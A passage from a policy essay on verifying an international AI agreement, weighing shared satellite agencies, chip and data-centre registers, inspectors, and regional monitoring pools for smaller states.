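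Leaks are a more serious objection. Baker and colleagues regard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and training algorithms as the most sensitive information in the industry. The United States objected in 1979 that members of a satellite agency would not keep its data secret. Leaked model weights, unlike a leaked photograph of a missile, give whoever obtains them a working copy of the system, and leaked training code may help someone build a system the agreement forbids. Clearly, not every party should receive everything the draft gives the two Council members, and it is doubtful whether even those two should.

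The objection is much weaker for information about buildings and chips. Baker and colleagues consider it less sensitive to declare who owns computing equipment than how it is used. A hostile state could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Anyone can already buy commercial satellite images of the largest data centres.

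A joint body might also become deadlocked, as Washington predicted in 1979. With a hundred members, at least one is likely to object to any inspection or finding. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the Council to two members, but two members deciding by consensus will also be deadlocked whenever one is accused of a violation, which is when the agreement matters most. The test ban network reduces this danger by sending out its data without a vote. An AI agreement could likewise distribute registers and inspection reports automatically and require votes only on inspections and violations.

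The best argument against a shared satellite agency for AI is that it would probably struggle to find the smallest clusters subject to monitoring under the draft. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft's limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size draws about 22 kW, including cooling, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home.

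Satellites are useless at that scale, whoever owns them. Even the sites with 10,000 chips would draw only about 14 MW, far less than the sites public analysts mostly study. Baker and colleagues therefore focus mainly on devices on the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

This is a good reason not to apply France's 1978 proposal to AI, but it is not a reason for smaller parties to go without pooled monitoring, because states can share inspectors and test results as well as satellites. In Europe, smaller countries gained more from the right to send inspectors to tank depots than from satellites they did not control. Requiring at least one inspector at each major data centre to come from a state outside the Council would give the other parties a witness. It would also be much cheaper than a satellite, though it would put one more foreign inspector close to a company's secrets.

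### Options short of a joint agency

The simplest change to the draft would be to require the technical body to send every party the chip registers, inspection results and pass or fail test results, while keeping code and models from all of them. Scher and colleagues note that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share for international verification. Parties could agree to publish the registers only for sites above a certain size, which would spare universities with a few dozen chips and make theft harder to plan.

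A duty to share works only if someone in the receiving country can use the data. A register might list 80,000 chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and a ministry in Montevideo would have no way to check the figure. Several smaller parties could solve this by hiring analysts for a joint centre. The centre would buy satellite images, estimate the power of each large site and compare the result with the register. It would not need its own satellites or anyone's permission. Weekly images of the largest sites would cost a few million dollars a year, which would be manageable if twenty countries shared the cost.

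Such a centre could find a large building missing from the register, or one that needed far more power than its declared chips could use. It could not tell whether a declared site was training a forbidden model, so it would also need inspection results. It would depend on image companies that sometimes comply with American requests. Despite these serious limits, the centre could open before any agreement existed and have trained staff ready when one did.

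Regional pools would suit countries that already cooperate. The EU Satellite Centre already has analysts, contracts with image companies and a system for sending reports to 27 governments, so it could start monitoring data centres fairly quickly if its members asked. Its findings would give EU governments a common basis for their own decisions, though China or the United States might dismiss them as European politics.

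A pool in South-East Asia might concentrate on records instead of images. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all host data centres and all fall under the American rule of November 2026. A company can register in one of them, import chips through a second and run them in a third. Customs officers in each country see only part of this, but they could follow the chips to the building where they are installed by comparing records. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could likewise compare deliveries of chipmaking machines with the output of the factories that received them. A mismatch might reveal an undeclared production line, which neither the United States nor China could be sure of finding alone.

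The order of negotiations may matter as much as the choice among these options. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China begin with hotlines and private disclosures to each other. Other countries then join by voluntarily reporting on their own data centres, in formats based on the bilateral ones. If the two countries design those formats only for each other, later members will probably find it hard to change who receives the reports. Governments that want access would do better to ask for it while participants in the dialogue announced in September 2026 are still deciding what to exchange.
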